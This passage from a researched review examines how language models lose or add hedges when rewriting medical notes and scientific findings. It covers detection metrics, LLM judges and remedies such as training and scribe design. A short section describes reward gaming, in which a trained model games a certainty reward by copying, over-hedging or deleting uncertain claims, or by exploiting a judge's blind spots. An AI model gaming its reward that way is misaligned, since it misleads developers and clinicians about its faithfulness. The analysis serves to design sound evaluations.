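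Entailment metrics use a classifier to judge whether the rewrite must be true if the source is. This test is suited to detecting inflation, since a drug that "may cause" headaches doesn't necessarily cause them. But it doesn't catch weakening, because a source that says "causes" supports a rewrite that says "may cause". A summary that weakened every claim could therefore still get a perfect score. Also checking whether the source must be true if the rewrite is would catch the weakening, but with whole documents it would penalise every summary for leaving things out.

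Question-answering metrics generate questions from the source or the summary, answer them using each text, and compare the answers. A natural question here is "What does the drug cause?", and the answer from both texts is "headaches". Only an unusual question, such as "Has anyone established that the drug causes headaches?", would reveal the difference.

Other tests split the rewrite into short claims and check each one against the source. Splitting can remove the hedge, for example by shortening "The trial suggests that the drug causes headaches" to "The drug causes headaches". The hedge also makes no difference if the checker accepts any claim that the source makes plausible. Vachhani and colleagues' inference-aware judge, for instance, would accept a claim of an ulcer with or without the word "likely".

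*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks sentences while the model writes them. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each part of the source, and gives a low score to any sentence that draws on no particular passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these scores separated faithful sentences from hallucinated ones at 0.77 for a medically trained model, but only 0.59 for a general one. "The drug causes headaches" would probably score well with either model, because it comes almost entirely from one source sentence.

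An LLM judge can check for hedges the summary dropped if prompted to, which makes it the most flexible of these tests and the hardest to evaluate.

### How the scores respond to edits

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics: one based on question answering, one on entailment, three models trained specifically for the task, and a GPT-4o-mini judge. They started with summaries that contained factual errors and compared minimal corrections made by a person with GPT-4 rewordings that were not meant to change any facts. A good metric should score the corrected summary higher than the original and the reworded one about the same.

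Correcting the errors did not meaningfully raise the question-answering metric's scores. Harmless rewording changed the scores of the entailment metric and two of the trained models too much. Adding empty filler to the end of a summary, such as "the document discusses", raised the scores of the entailment metric and the trained models by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting an error did. The score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a sentence declaring that the summary matched the document.

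None of these edits targeted hedges. But if filler can change a score that much, a small drop in the score is poor evidence that a summary has omitted a hedge such as "may".

The GPT judge was the most reliable of the six, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles that other researchers had altered to contain false claims. With these articles, the judge scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for the unaltered articles. A judge might similarly accept "smoking causes lung cancer" as a summary of an early paper that only raised the possibility, because its training data included later evidence that the claim is true.

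Liu and colleagues found a different weakness in these tests when they planted overcalls in hospital records. Many of the resulting discharge summaries mentioned the unsupported diagnosis, yet ROUGE-L, BERTScore, an LLM judge's quality ratings and the share of supported claims showed no detectable change. One extra possibility changes few of the words in a long summary. The claim checker could also count the diagnosis as supported, because the record listed it as possible.

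### An error category for overstatement

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a system that trains language models to grade medical text by how much harm its errors could do. MedVAL's error types include "overstating intensity", which covers exaggerated urgency, severity or confidence, and a matching type for understatement.

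This scheme counts changing "may cause" to "causes" as an error, but it puts that error in the same category as changing "moderate" to "severe" or "this week" to "today". The category total therefore can't show how often summaries dropped hedges. The scheme also has no separate category for a lost attribution or for a planned test recorded as done.

Twelve physicians used the list to mark errors in 840 texts that models had written. Fabricated claims made up 45.7 per cent of the errors, missing claims 14 per cent and incorrect recommendations 12.6 per cent. The other eight types made up the remaining 27.7 per cent. The researchers had told the models to put inconsistencies into about three quarters of the texts, so these proportions don't show which errors models make unprompted. The instructions specified how harmful the inconsistencies should be but not what kind, so there was no guarantee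 that many would involve hedges.

In one example, a radiologist found no opacity "to suggest a pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, but the model's summary ended with "Suggestive of pneumonia". A physician graded this as high risk. A judge without MedVAL's training graded it as low risk and objected instead to the statement that there was no opacity, which was close to what the radiologist had written.

MedVAL's training raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, from 66.2 to 82.8 per cent on the task of telling safe texts from unsafe ones. However, the main results depend on the level of risk a judge assigns, not the type of error it finds, so a judge could score well by catching invented drugs and wrong doses while missing most of the lost hedges.

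### Labelling findings as present, absent or possible

Medical software used a more direct approach long before LLM judges. NegEx, a simple algorithm from 2001, looks for phrases such as "no evidence of" and "denies" and marks nearby findings as absent. In 2010, teams in the i2b2 research competition labeled each medical problem in a clinical note as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or belonging to someone other than the patient. Teams in another competition that year, CoNLL-2010, had to find hedged sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. For the biology papers, they also had to mark the words each hedge applied to.

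A program could check a rewrite by labeling the same finding in both texts and comparing the labels. If an ulcer is "possible" in the source and "present" in the rewrite, the rewrite has inflated the claim. The hypothetical and conditional labels could also catch some cases where the rewrite states such a finding as fact, and the label for other people would catch a rewrite that attributes a father's ulcer to his son.

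The labels are too coarse to show smaller shifts, though. "Probably pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" would both count as possible, although a doctor might treat one patient and only observe the other. The most common swap clinicians made in the University of California's notes, from "likely" to "possibly", would also leave the label unchanged.

Liu and colleagues used a modern version of this method to find their overcalls. A language model read each pair of discharge summaries and labelled the planted diagnosis as confirmed, possible or absent. In 22 of 24 pairs, the labels agreed with a clinician's verdict on whether the overcall had propagated. The model found all ten cases that the clinician found, so its two errors were false alarms. A second model, GPT-OSS, produced propagation rates within one percentage point of the first model's.

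The narrow check worked where the general quality scores had failed. Its task was easier than the one a hospital's software would face, because the researchers specified which diagnosis to look for. All ten of the propagated diagnoses that the clinician confirmed were worded as possibilities, so the review shows that the model could detect whether a diagnosis was present, but not how well it would detect a possible diagnosis being restated as a confirmed one.

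### Comparing the two texts directly

Because certainty is a matter of degree, an alternative to labels is to score how certain each text sounds and calculate the difference. The classifiers that often missed strengthening in Belem and colleagues' trials work this way. One of them gave the sentence "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA" (a muscle-wasting disease) a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised the score only to 0.999. The researchers call this saturation, meaning that the classifier already rated hedged sentences so highly that their scores could barely rise.

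A language model, gpt-5.4-nano, had similar trouble when it scored sentences one at a time. It often gave the original and edited versions the same score, and the median difference was about zero.

Showing a model both sentences together worked much better. These results are from an early version of the judge, gpt-5.4-mini, on 100 pairs of each kind. A pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the two sentences changed the answer.

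| Intended change in the edited sentence | Judge: firmer | Judge: weaker | Judge: tie | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Weaker | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

The judge almost always detected a deliberate change, but it also reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that should have had none. It rated the edited sentence firmer in nine of those pairs and weaker in four. Belem and colleagues later found a similar imbalance in models' rewrites, and the judge could therefore account for some of it.

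A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a judge catches 95 per cent of real changes and reports a change in 13 per cent of unchanged pairs, then

true rate = (measured rate − 0.13) ÷ (0.95 − 0.13)

The lowest rate for plain paraphrases of scientific findings would fall from 37.5 per cent to about 30 per cent. The rate for human journalists would fall from 23.9 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the models would look worse compared with the journalists.

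These corrected figures are only illustrative. The final judge had five possible answers instead of three, and its instructions included a worked example of a tie. Three of the researchers also labelled a sample of the pairs by hand and agreed poorly on those with no intended change, so some of the 13 apparent errors may have been real differences.

### How well people agree

To validate the final judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people and excluded nine who failed attention or speed checks. The remaining 129 each compared 20 pairs of sentences. The 240 pairs came from the models' paraphrases and news versions of scientific findings.

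Agreement among the participants was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To take part, they had to match the majority's answer on at least four of five practice pairs, so the general public might agree even less. Low agreement is common in research on certainty. One reader may take "we show" as proof, while another takes it as the usual way to begin a sentence in a scientific paper.

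Participants agreed too little for any one person's answers to serve as the standard, so the researchers compared each participant's answers with the average of everyone else's. The average correlation was 0.34 for a person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore matched average opinion better than a typical participant did, though still far from perfectly.

This supports using the judge to estimate how often a model changes certainty across hundreds of sentences, as long as its errors aren't too skewed in one direction. It is weaker support for trusting the judge's verdict on a single sentence in a patient's note. The judge contradicted its first answer on 7 to 18 per cent of the scientific pairs when their order was reversed. It tended to examine the second text more thoroughly, and sometimes found hedges there that it hadn't mentioned when the same text came first. GPT-5.1, a stronger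 model, failed to resolve about a third of these conflicts.

The participants were American graduates reading about science, so the study didn't test whether the judge's scores match clinicians' assessments of radiology reports. At least one of the judge's scores on a report looks wrong. A radiologist had written that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". In the rewrite, this became a statement that it was difficult to tell from the scan whether there was any fluid. The judge gave the rewrite the highest possible score for added certainty, although if anything it sounds less certain.

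The older classifier made the opposite kind of mistake on another report. It missed the change from "concerning for pneumonia" to "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia", which the judge detected. A hospital could learn which errors each method makes with little effort by reading a few dozen of the cases where two methods disagree.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Belem and colleagues' judge only had to decide which text sounded firmer. A reviewer of a whole medical note also has to decide which problems are worth reporting, and that decision can depend largely on the reviewer's instructions.

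Fox and colleagues measured this in their census of AI scribes. They had Claude Opus 5 repeat its review of 115 notes, containing 1,295 possible errors, with the same transcripts and settings but more lenient instructions. The original instructions were strict and favoured rejecting possible errors. The lenient ones were to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

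| Reviewer | Instructions | Possible errors accepted (%) | Notes with an accepted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | strict | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | strict | 17.8 | 54.8 |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | strict | 10.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | lenient | 79.0 | 96.5 |

Changing the instructions raised the share of accepted errors from 9.3 to 79 per cent, even though the scribes' notes were identical. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 under the strict instructions had a smaller effect, but still doubled the share of notes with an error. The lenient reviewer accepted everything the strict panel had, plus 889 more.

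Which rate is appropriate depends on its use. A hospital needs the strict rate to know how many notes contain something indefensible, and something closer to the lenient rate to know how much tidying its doctors will have to do. But a company could make its scribe look several times more accurate by choosing the more favorable instructions and publishing only the result.

The instructions also affect some kinds of error more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share accepted rose from 4.3 to 88.5 per cent. A strict reviewer could defend leaving Tom's pacing under Objective because he did pace, but a lenient one would probably want to move it.

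Clinicians can't easily settle which standard to use, because they disagree too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether errors that someone had flagged in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 after allowing for chance, about as low as that of the people who compared the scientific sentences. (The two studies used different measures of agreement, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.)

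### Counting the claims that disappear

A test of certainty can also reward a model for leaving difficult claims out. In a hypothetical example, a source contains 40 claims and a model's rewrite keeps 34, of which seven are firmer than in the source, two are weaker and 25 are unchanged. If a second model writes the same text but deletes the seven firmer claims, none of its 27 claims are firmer than in the source.

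| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that reappear | 34 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Inflation | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Deflation | 2 of 34 (5.9%) | 2 of 27 (7.4%) |
| Omission | 6 of 40 (15%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |

If a company reported only inflation, the second model would look perfect even though a doctor reading its version would miss seven claims, which could easily be the tentative diagnoses that most needed following up. Its deflation rate is higher, although it weakened the same two claims, because fewer claims remained to be compared. The three rates therefore need to appear together, with the counts behind them.

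Rewrites can also add claims, so a complete report would include a fourth rate, the addition rate. If three of the 37 claims in the first model's rewrite match nothing in the source, its addition rate is 8.1 per cent. Without this rate, a model could delete "might not have eaten lunch", add "reduced appetite" as a new claim, and avoid the penalty for inflating the original.

Omissions are harder to detect automatically than additions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight kinds of LLM judge on pairs of notes that were identical except for one flaw, and measured how often each judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Rewording the instructions and having several judges vote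 did not solve the problem.

It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Even so, a pipeline that did this caught only 24.6 per cent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. An automatic count of omissions is therefore likely to be too low, and people should check a sample of the missing claims by hand.

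### What a sound test would include

A sound test would start by dividing both texts into claims, keeping each claim's hedges and attributions, and matching the claims that concern the same thing. Researchers also need to validate the matching. Belem and colleagues checked theirs only informally, on 160 pairs that they also used to improve the instructions. The test should also record which section each claim comes from. Otherwise the program might match a symptom under Subjective with the same symptom under Objective and miss the error.

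The test would then compare each part of epistemic status separately. Here is how that might look for some unfaithful rewrites of Tom's note, including the constructed line about his GP.

| Plain note | Rewrite | Source | Basis | Certainty | Done or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said the neighbours were listening | neighbours were listening | Tom → support worker | Tom's word → not given | firmer | same |
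| might not have eaten lunch | did not eat lunch | same | same | firmer | same |
| will ring his GP about the tablets | GP contacted regarding medication | same | same | same | planned → done |

A single certainty score would probably miss the third change and would give the first two the same result, even though one needs Tom's name restored and the other needs a "might". The comparison should run in both orders and allow "no clear difference" as an answer. It should also record whether a change is slight or clear, because readers will care if "may" becomes "does" but might not care if it becomes "could".

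The test's designers should try it on texts with known changes before anyone uses it on real rewrites. *GO FIGURE* (2020) sets out five conditions for a measure of factual accuracy, including that the score should follow the actual level of accuracy and correlate with human judgement. It checks whether the score follows accuracy by using summaries with different amounts of error, across several subjects and types of error. A test for epistemic status would need a separate set of texts for each column of the table, with no changes in some texts, a few in others and many in the rest. The texts with no changes are essential because they show how often the test reports a problem when there is none.

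The people who validate the test should resemble those who will read the summaries: clinicians for medical notes, and social workers and perhaps the people described for care records. Researchers should publish how often the validators agreed on each part of epistemic status, because a single average would hide differences between the parts. Validators will probably agree more readily that a call to the GP was planned than on how certain "appears to be" sounds.

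Published results should include the judge's full instructions and the name and version of the model. Ideally, researchers would also run a sample with a stricter and a more lenient set of instructions and report both rates. A hospital comparing two scribes would need to run both through the same test, since a difference between the companies' own figures might come entirely from using different judges.

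## Can prompting, training or system design prevent it?

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the source's certainty. Belem and colleagues tried this on their scientific sentences by adding three instructions, one after another, to the original prompts: keep the meaning, add no unsupported content, and don't change the certainty of the text. With all three, average certainty distortion across the five models fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for plain paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news rewrites.

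The news rewrites improved about twice as much as the paraphrases and ended up nearly level with them. Instructions therefore seem able to remove most of the distortion that a newspaper style adds, but much less of the distortion that occurs without it. That is discouraging for Tom's support worker, whose request is closer to a plain paraphrase.

Asking the models to keep the meaning and add nothing reduced strengthening and weakening in roughly equal proportion. Only the instruction about certainty changed the balance between them. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that were firmer than their source fell from 26.7 to 19.4 per cent, while the share that were weaker fell only from 23.9 to 20.7 per cent. Judged by the average, the bias had gone, but about 40 per cent of the sentences still had the wrong certainty, or about a third after a rough correction for the judge's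 false alarms. A note that turns a possible ulcer into a definite one and a definite allergy into a possible one still contains two errors, even if they cancel out in the average.

The instructions always came in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show how well the certainty instruction works alone. Belem and colleagues suggest but did not test two other methods: showing the model examples, and generating several rewrites and rejecting those that change the certainty.

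Other researchers often write prompts that forbid only overstatement. The prompt for handover summaries in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark on diagnostic uncertainty, includes the line "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) has a "hedging fidelity" rule for lay summaries of science, which is to write "may be associated with" rather than "causes". Neither prompt forbids weakening a firm statement. This omission could matter with a model like GPT-6-astra, which often softens authors' claims.

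### What a real scribe prompt contains

Asgari and colleagues published the prompts from their 18 rounds of testing at the scribe company Tortus. One contains a rule against guessing at causes: "DO NOT add associate or relate causes for medical conditions" unless the physician has explicitly specified them. The same prompt describes every decision as life or death, forbids anything that isn't in the transcript, and requires "[NOT MENTIONED]" for anything the transcript doesn't cover. Given this prompt, GPT-4 produced four major and five minor hallucinations in 25 notes.

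That low number doesn't show that the rule about causes worked, because none of the paper's comparisons changes only that rule. Another round kept the rule but had the model first break the transcript into separate facts, and the model produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations. A later prompt dropped the rule and produced only one major hallucination, but it also had a different template, more detailed style instructions and an option to mark a problem's status as "unknown".

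Some instructions in the company's prompts encouraged errors that the same prompts were meant to prevent. One early prompt banned any added content, but also asked the model to take its assessment to "the highest level of diagnosis that you can". For the man with burning stomach pain, this comes close to telling the model to write "Peptic ulcer disease". Another prompt had the model write "No known allergies" if nobody had mentioned allergies, so the note would read the same whether the patient had said no or had never been asked. The notes from that round had more major hallucinations than those from the company's best earlier prompt, although other things had also changed. To reduce overstatement, it makes sense to look for instructions like these before adding another ban.

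In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarise a claim they disagree with as faithfully as one they accept. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, such as a true and a false version of the same finding. Explicitly telling the models to be faithful raised the share of faithful summaries of documents they disagreed with by a median of 8.8 percentage points. GPT-4o gained 17.5 points, but five of the 15 models didn't benefit, and Gemma 3 (12B) lost 6.6 points.

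Gemma had often reported the disputed claim as written and then added a disclaimer, which the researchers counted as faithful. Their instruction forbade adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out open disclaimers as well as silent corrections. A scribe under a similar ban might stop noting that part of the recording was inaudible.

### Training on the source's certainty

Training could change which rewrite a model is most likely to produce. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write faithful professional versions of many plain notes and training raises the probability the model assigns to them. For "might not have eaten lunch", the target could be "may not have eaten lunch". The examples would also need to include plenty of firm statements, or the model might learn to hedge everything.

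Preference training uses two rewrites of the same source, one faithful and one inflated. In the common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), a copy of the model from before training serves as a reference. For each rewrite y of a source x, let

r(y) = log [p_new(y | x) ÷ p_old(y | x)]

This is positive if training has made the rewrite more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Training then reduces

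loss = −log σ(β × [r(faithful) − r(inflated)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss shrinks as the faithful rewrite gains on the inflated one. To discourage deflation as well, some of the rejected rewrites would have to be weaker than their sources.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require rewrites prepared in advance, because a pairwise judge like Belem and colleagues' could score the model's own attempts against the source. They propose all three kinds of training but tested none.

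Zahraei and colleagues repeated only the preference stage of training for a small open model, Tülu 3 (8B), using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred text was a faithful summary of a claim the model disputed. The share of documents whose claims it disputed that it summarised faithfully rose from 74.1 to 86.7 per cent. The gap between these and the documents it agreed with fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

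The researchers' definition requires a faithful summary to keep the strength of the claim, so changing "confirmed" to "alleges" counts as a failure. But their documents present each claim as the conclusion of a large study, which leaves little room for making a tentative claim firmer. They also didn't check whether the retraining made the model less capable or less safe.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a medical version of the idea. A model drafts discharge instructions and revises them with the help of software that detects hallucinations. Training then favours the revision over the first draft, so people don't need to label the pairs. However, the study counts unsupported medical entities, and "peptic ulcer disease" is the same entity with or without "possible". Training based on such counts would not reward the model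 for restoring the hedge.

*TrueBrief* (2026) found that preference training for faithful summaries depended heavily on data quality, and that faithfulness scores dropped when the researchers added much more hallucination to the data. For training a model to preserve the source's level of certainty, the most useful pair may be one whose rejected rewrite differs from the faithful version by a single "may". If the rejected rewrite also contained an invented drug, the model could learn only to avoid the drug.

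### The model's doubt and the author's doubt

Other work trains models to express uncertainty, but only their own uncertainty about their answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues did this with quiz questions in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). For each of 5,654 questions, they drew ten answers from a model and estimated its confidence in each answer from how rarely the others contradicted it. They converted these estimates into words, such as "possible" for 40 to 55 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 90 per cent. A second model rewrote the answers to include these words, and the researchers trained the first model on the rewritten answers.

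They scored each response by

F = 1 − average of |D − C|

where D is how decisive a statement sounds and C is the model's confidence in it. They then averaged the scores across levels of confidence, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to the confidence. One model, OLMo 2 (13B), improved from 0.52 to 0.78, whereas simply asking it to express uncertainty brought it only to 0.58. Its accuracy on the same set of questions slipped from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half, on a single graphics processor.

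This is a good result for question answering, but the same method could make rewriting worse. Suppose a model rewrites Tom's note ten times and writes "did not eat lunch" every time. Because the ten versions agree, the method would treat the model as certain and train it to write that Tom certainly did not eat lunch, even though the model has only repeated the same mistake. For a rewrite, C has to be the certainty that the support worker expressed, which sampling from the model cannot reveal.

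The rest of the method could still be useful. Researchers could measure how certain each source claim is, choose a hedge to match, work it into a professional sentence and train a model on the pairs. Eikema and colleagues also found that hedges inside the sentence worked better than a stock phrase at the end, such as "It is likely", which scored 0.73 with the same model.

### Rewards that a model can satisfy the wrong way

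A model trained to maximise a score may find an easier way to do it than its developers intended. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the average increase in certainty among the claims kept in the rewrite. A model could then get a perfect score by copying the source, hedging every sentence or deleting whatever is uncertain.

A fuller reward could start with a rating for professional style, from 0 to 1, and then subtract a penalty. The penalty would be the total size of the certainty changes in either direction, plus one for each missing or added claim, all divided by the number of claims in the source. Here are both rewards for some rewrites of Tom's three-claim note, with made-up ratings.

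| Rewrite | Style | Errors | Simple reward | Fuller reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and professional | 0.9 | none | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Copy of the source | 0.2 | none | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| "Possibly" added to the pacing and the remark | 0.8 | two claims weaker by 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Lunch left out | 0.9 | one claim missing | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "Did not eat lunch" | 0.9 | one claim firmer by 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

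Only the fuller reward ranks the faithful rewrite first. It also ranks a rewrite that states something about lunch with false certainty above one that leaves lunch out, and some clinics would want the reverse. Setting the weights therefore partly means deciding which errors do more harm, and clinicians should have a say.

A judge could also work through a checklist. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty in summaries, including whether a summary omits hedges or presents a hypothesis as established fact. One covers attribution and four test only for overstatement, so a model trained on them might still learn to hedge too much.

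Experiments with related rewards have had this kind of trouble. *MaxIM* (2026) trained a model to keep a running summary of a conversation and rewarded it partly for retaining enough information. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that checked consistency, contradictions rose from 4.27 to 6.48 per cent, which they attribute to the remaining reward favouring speculative claims. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which also concerns a model's own uncertainty, standard reinforcement learning often led to gibberish, even after an extensive search for better settings, so the researchers added a penalty for gibberish.

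The judge's mistakes are another loophole. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of strengthened claim, training will make that kind more common while the scores improve. Researchers would need to evaluate the trained model with a different judge and with human readers.

### Letting the clinician confirm the facts first

A scribe can also give clinicians a list of short facts, which is easier to check than a finished note. In *FactsR*, Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues (2025) describe a system like this from Corti, their employer. During the consultation, one model drafts facts from the latest part of the transcript, another checks each fact against it, and a third rewrites those that fail. The clinician can delete or add facts as they appear. A final model then writes the note from the list, without using the transcript.

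This should help with unwarranted certainty because a doctor is more likely to question "Peptic ulcer disease" on a short list than in the middle of a paragraph, and can do so while the patient is still in the room. But the experiment didn't test that. It compared generated notes on 57 mock consultations with clinicians' notes, using a language model to match their content. In this table, completeness is the share of the clinician's note that the generated note covers, adjusted for content that wasn't in the transcript. Conciseness is the share of the generated note that also appears in the clinician's, and groundedness is the share that appears in the transcript. All figures are percentages.

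| Note written from | Completeness | Conciseness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 80.2 | 85.1 | 97.1 |
| Extracted facts | 81.4 | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Facts, with irrelevant ones removed | 82.1 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Facts, with irrelevant ones removed and missing ones added | 93.1 | 94.8 | 91.4 |

Hansen and colleagues simulated a clinician's edits to the facts by removing those absent from the clinician's note and adding any that appeared only in the note. They then scored the result against the same note, so the high scores in the last row are unsurprising. They acknowledge this circularity.

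Groundedness fell by about five points before any of this editing. Some of the drop may come from errors in the matching, and the clinicians' own notes also scored 92.2. But extracting facts first also went badly in the Tortus tests. Extraction doesn't seem to be a safeguard by itself, and it adds another step where a hedge can be lost. If the list of facts has "did not eat lunch", the "might" never reaches the model that writes the note. Tortus's extraction prompt included an instruction to keep adverbs of frequency and quantity, such as "sometimes", but none about words like "might".

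The simulated clinician removed an average of 6.3 facts per note and added 4.1. Hansen and colleagues count each removal as a click and each addition as a dictated sentence, so a doctor who saw 20 patients in a day would make about 126 clicks and dictate 82 sentences. That may still be less work than correcting 20 finished notes, but the study didn't measure anyone's time.

### Linking each sentence to its source

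Links from the note to the transcript would let a reviewer check a suspicious sentence quickly. Someone who clicked on "Peptic ulcer disease" would see that the doctor ordered a breath test but made no diagnosis. Yan and colleagues generate such links from the same attention weights they use to score sentences. Their links matched the right source sentences with F1 scores of over 92 per cent for radiology reports and 88 per cent for medical conversations. The method requires access to the attention weights but no extra training or second model.

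The scores can also show which sentences to hold back for a clinician to review. With a medically trained model, withholding the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of the output raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. In an output of 100 sentences, the 20 withheld would include about 16 of the 38 unfaithful ones. The other 22 would stay in the note, and a reader might trust them more because the software hadn't flagged them.

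Those 22 would probably include most of the lost hedges, which these scores are poorly suited to detecting. A reviewer could see such a change by clicking a link, but only if they already had a reason to click on it.

### Blank fields and separate suggestions

Some of the Tortus prompts addressed certainty more directly by giving each entry in the problem list a status, which could be active, suspected, confirmed, past or, in later versions, unknown. "Peptic ulcer disease: suspected" would have avoided the main fault in the note about the man with stomach pain. A status is also harder to lose than a hedge in a sentence. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which studies how AI agents compress their memories, points out that a compressor can't tell a written qualifier from padding, and questions storing a claim's status inside the sentence.

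The Tortus tests didn't isolate the effect of the status field. The field is also as coarse as the "possible" label discussed earlier, and it preserves the doubt only until someone copies the diagnosis into a document without such a field.

Blank fields are useful for the same reason. The form-filling experiments described earlier suggest that at least some models are more likely to invent an entry when they can't leave a box empty. Tortus had GPT-4 write "[NOT MENTIONED]" in forms for electronic records, and the last version of those forms had only three hallucinations in 25 notes. The company didn't test the same forms without that option, so its effect is unknown. Including blank fields also makes the note longer and duller, and a doctor may start to skip the boxes that do contain something.

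For some information, the safest design is to leave the model out. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a nursing handover system in Taiwan that originally used a model to organise patients' vital signs. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt to forbid new values and inferences, and required nurses to confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now displays the recorded vital signs directly. The developers kept the model for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

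A diagnosis nobody spoke can't be copied from anywhere, so it belongs with the suggestions outside the note, where the doctor can accept or reject it. Neither the FactsR study nor the Tortus experiments tested this arrangement. It would give the doctor more decisions to make and could bring the scribe under medical device rules.

It also wouldn't stop a doctor from accepting a plausible suggestion too readily. Asking for the doctor's own assessment before showing the model's would reduce that risk, but the doctor would have to dictate another sentence. If the only buttons are "accept" and "reject", a doctor who thinks an ulcer is only possible can't answer accurately, and accepting the suggestion would put "Peptic ulcer disease" back in the note.
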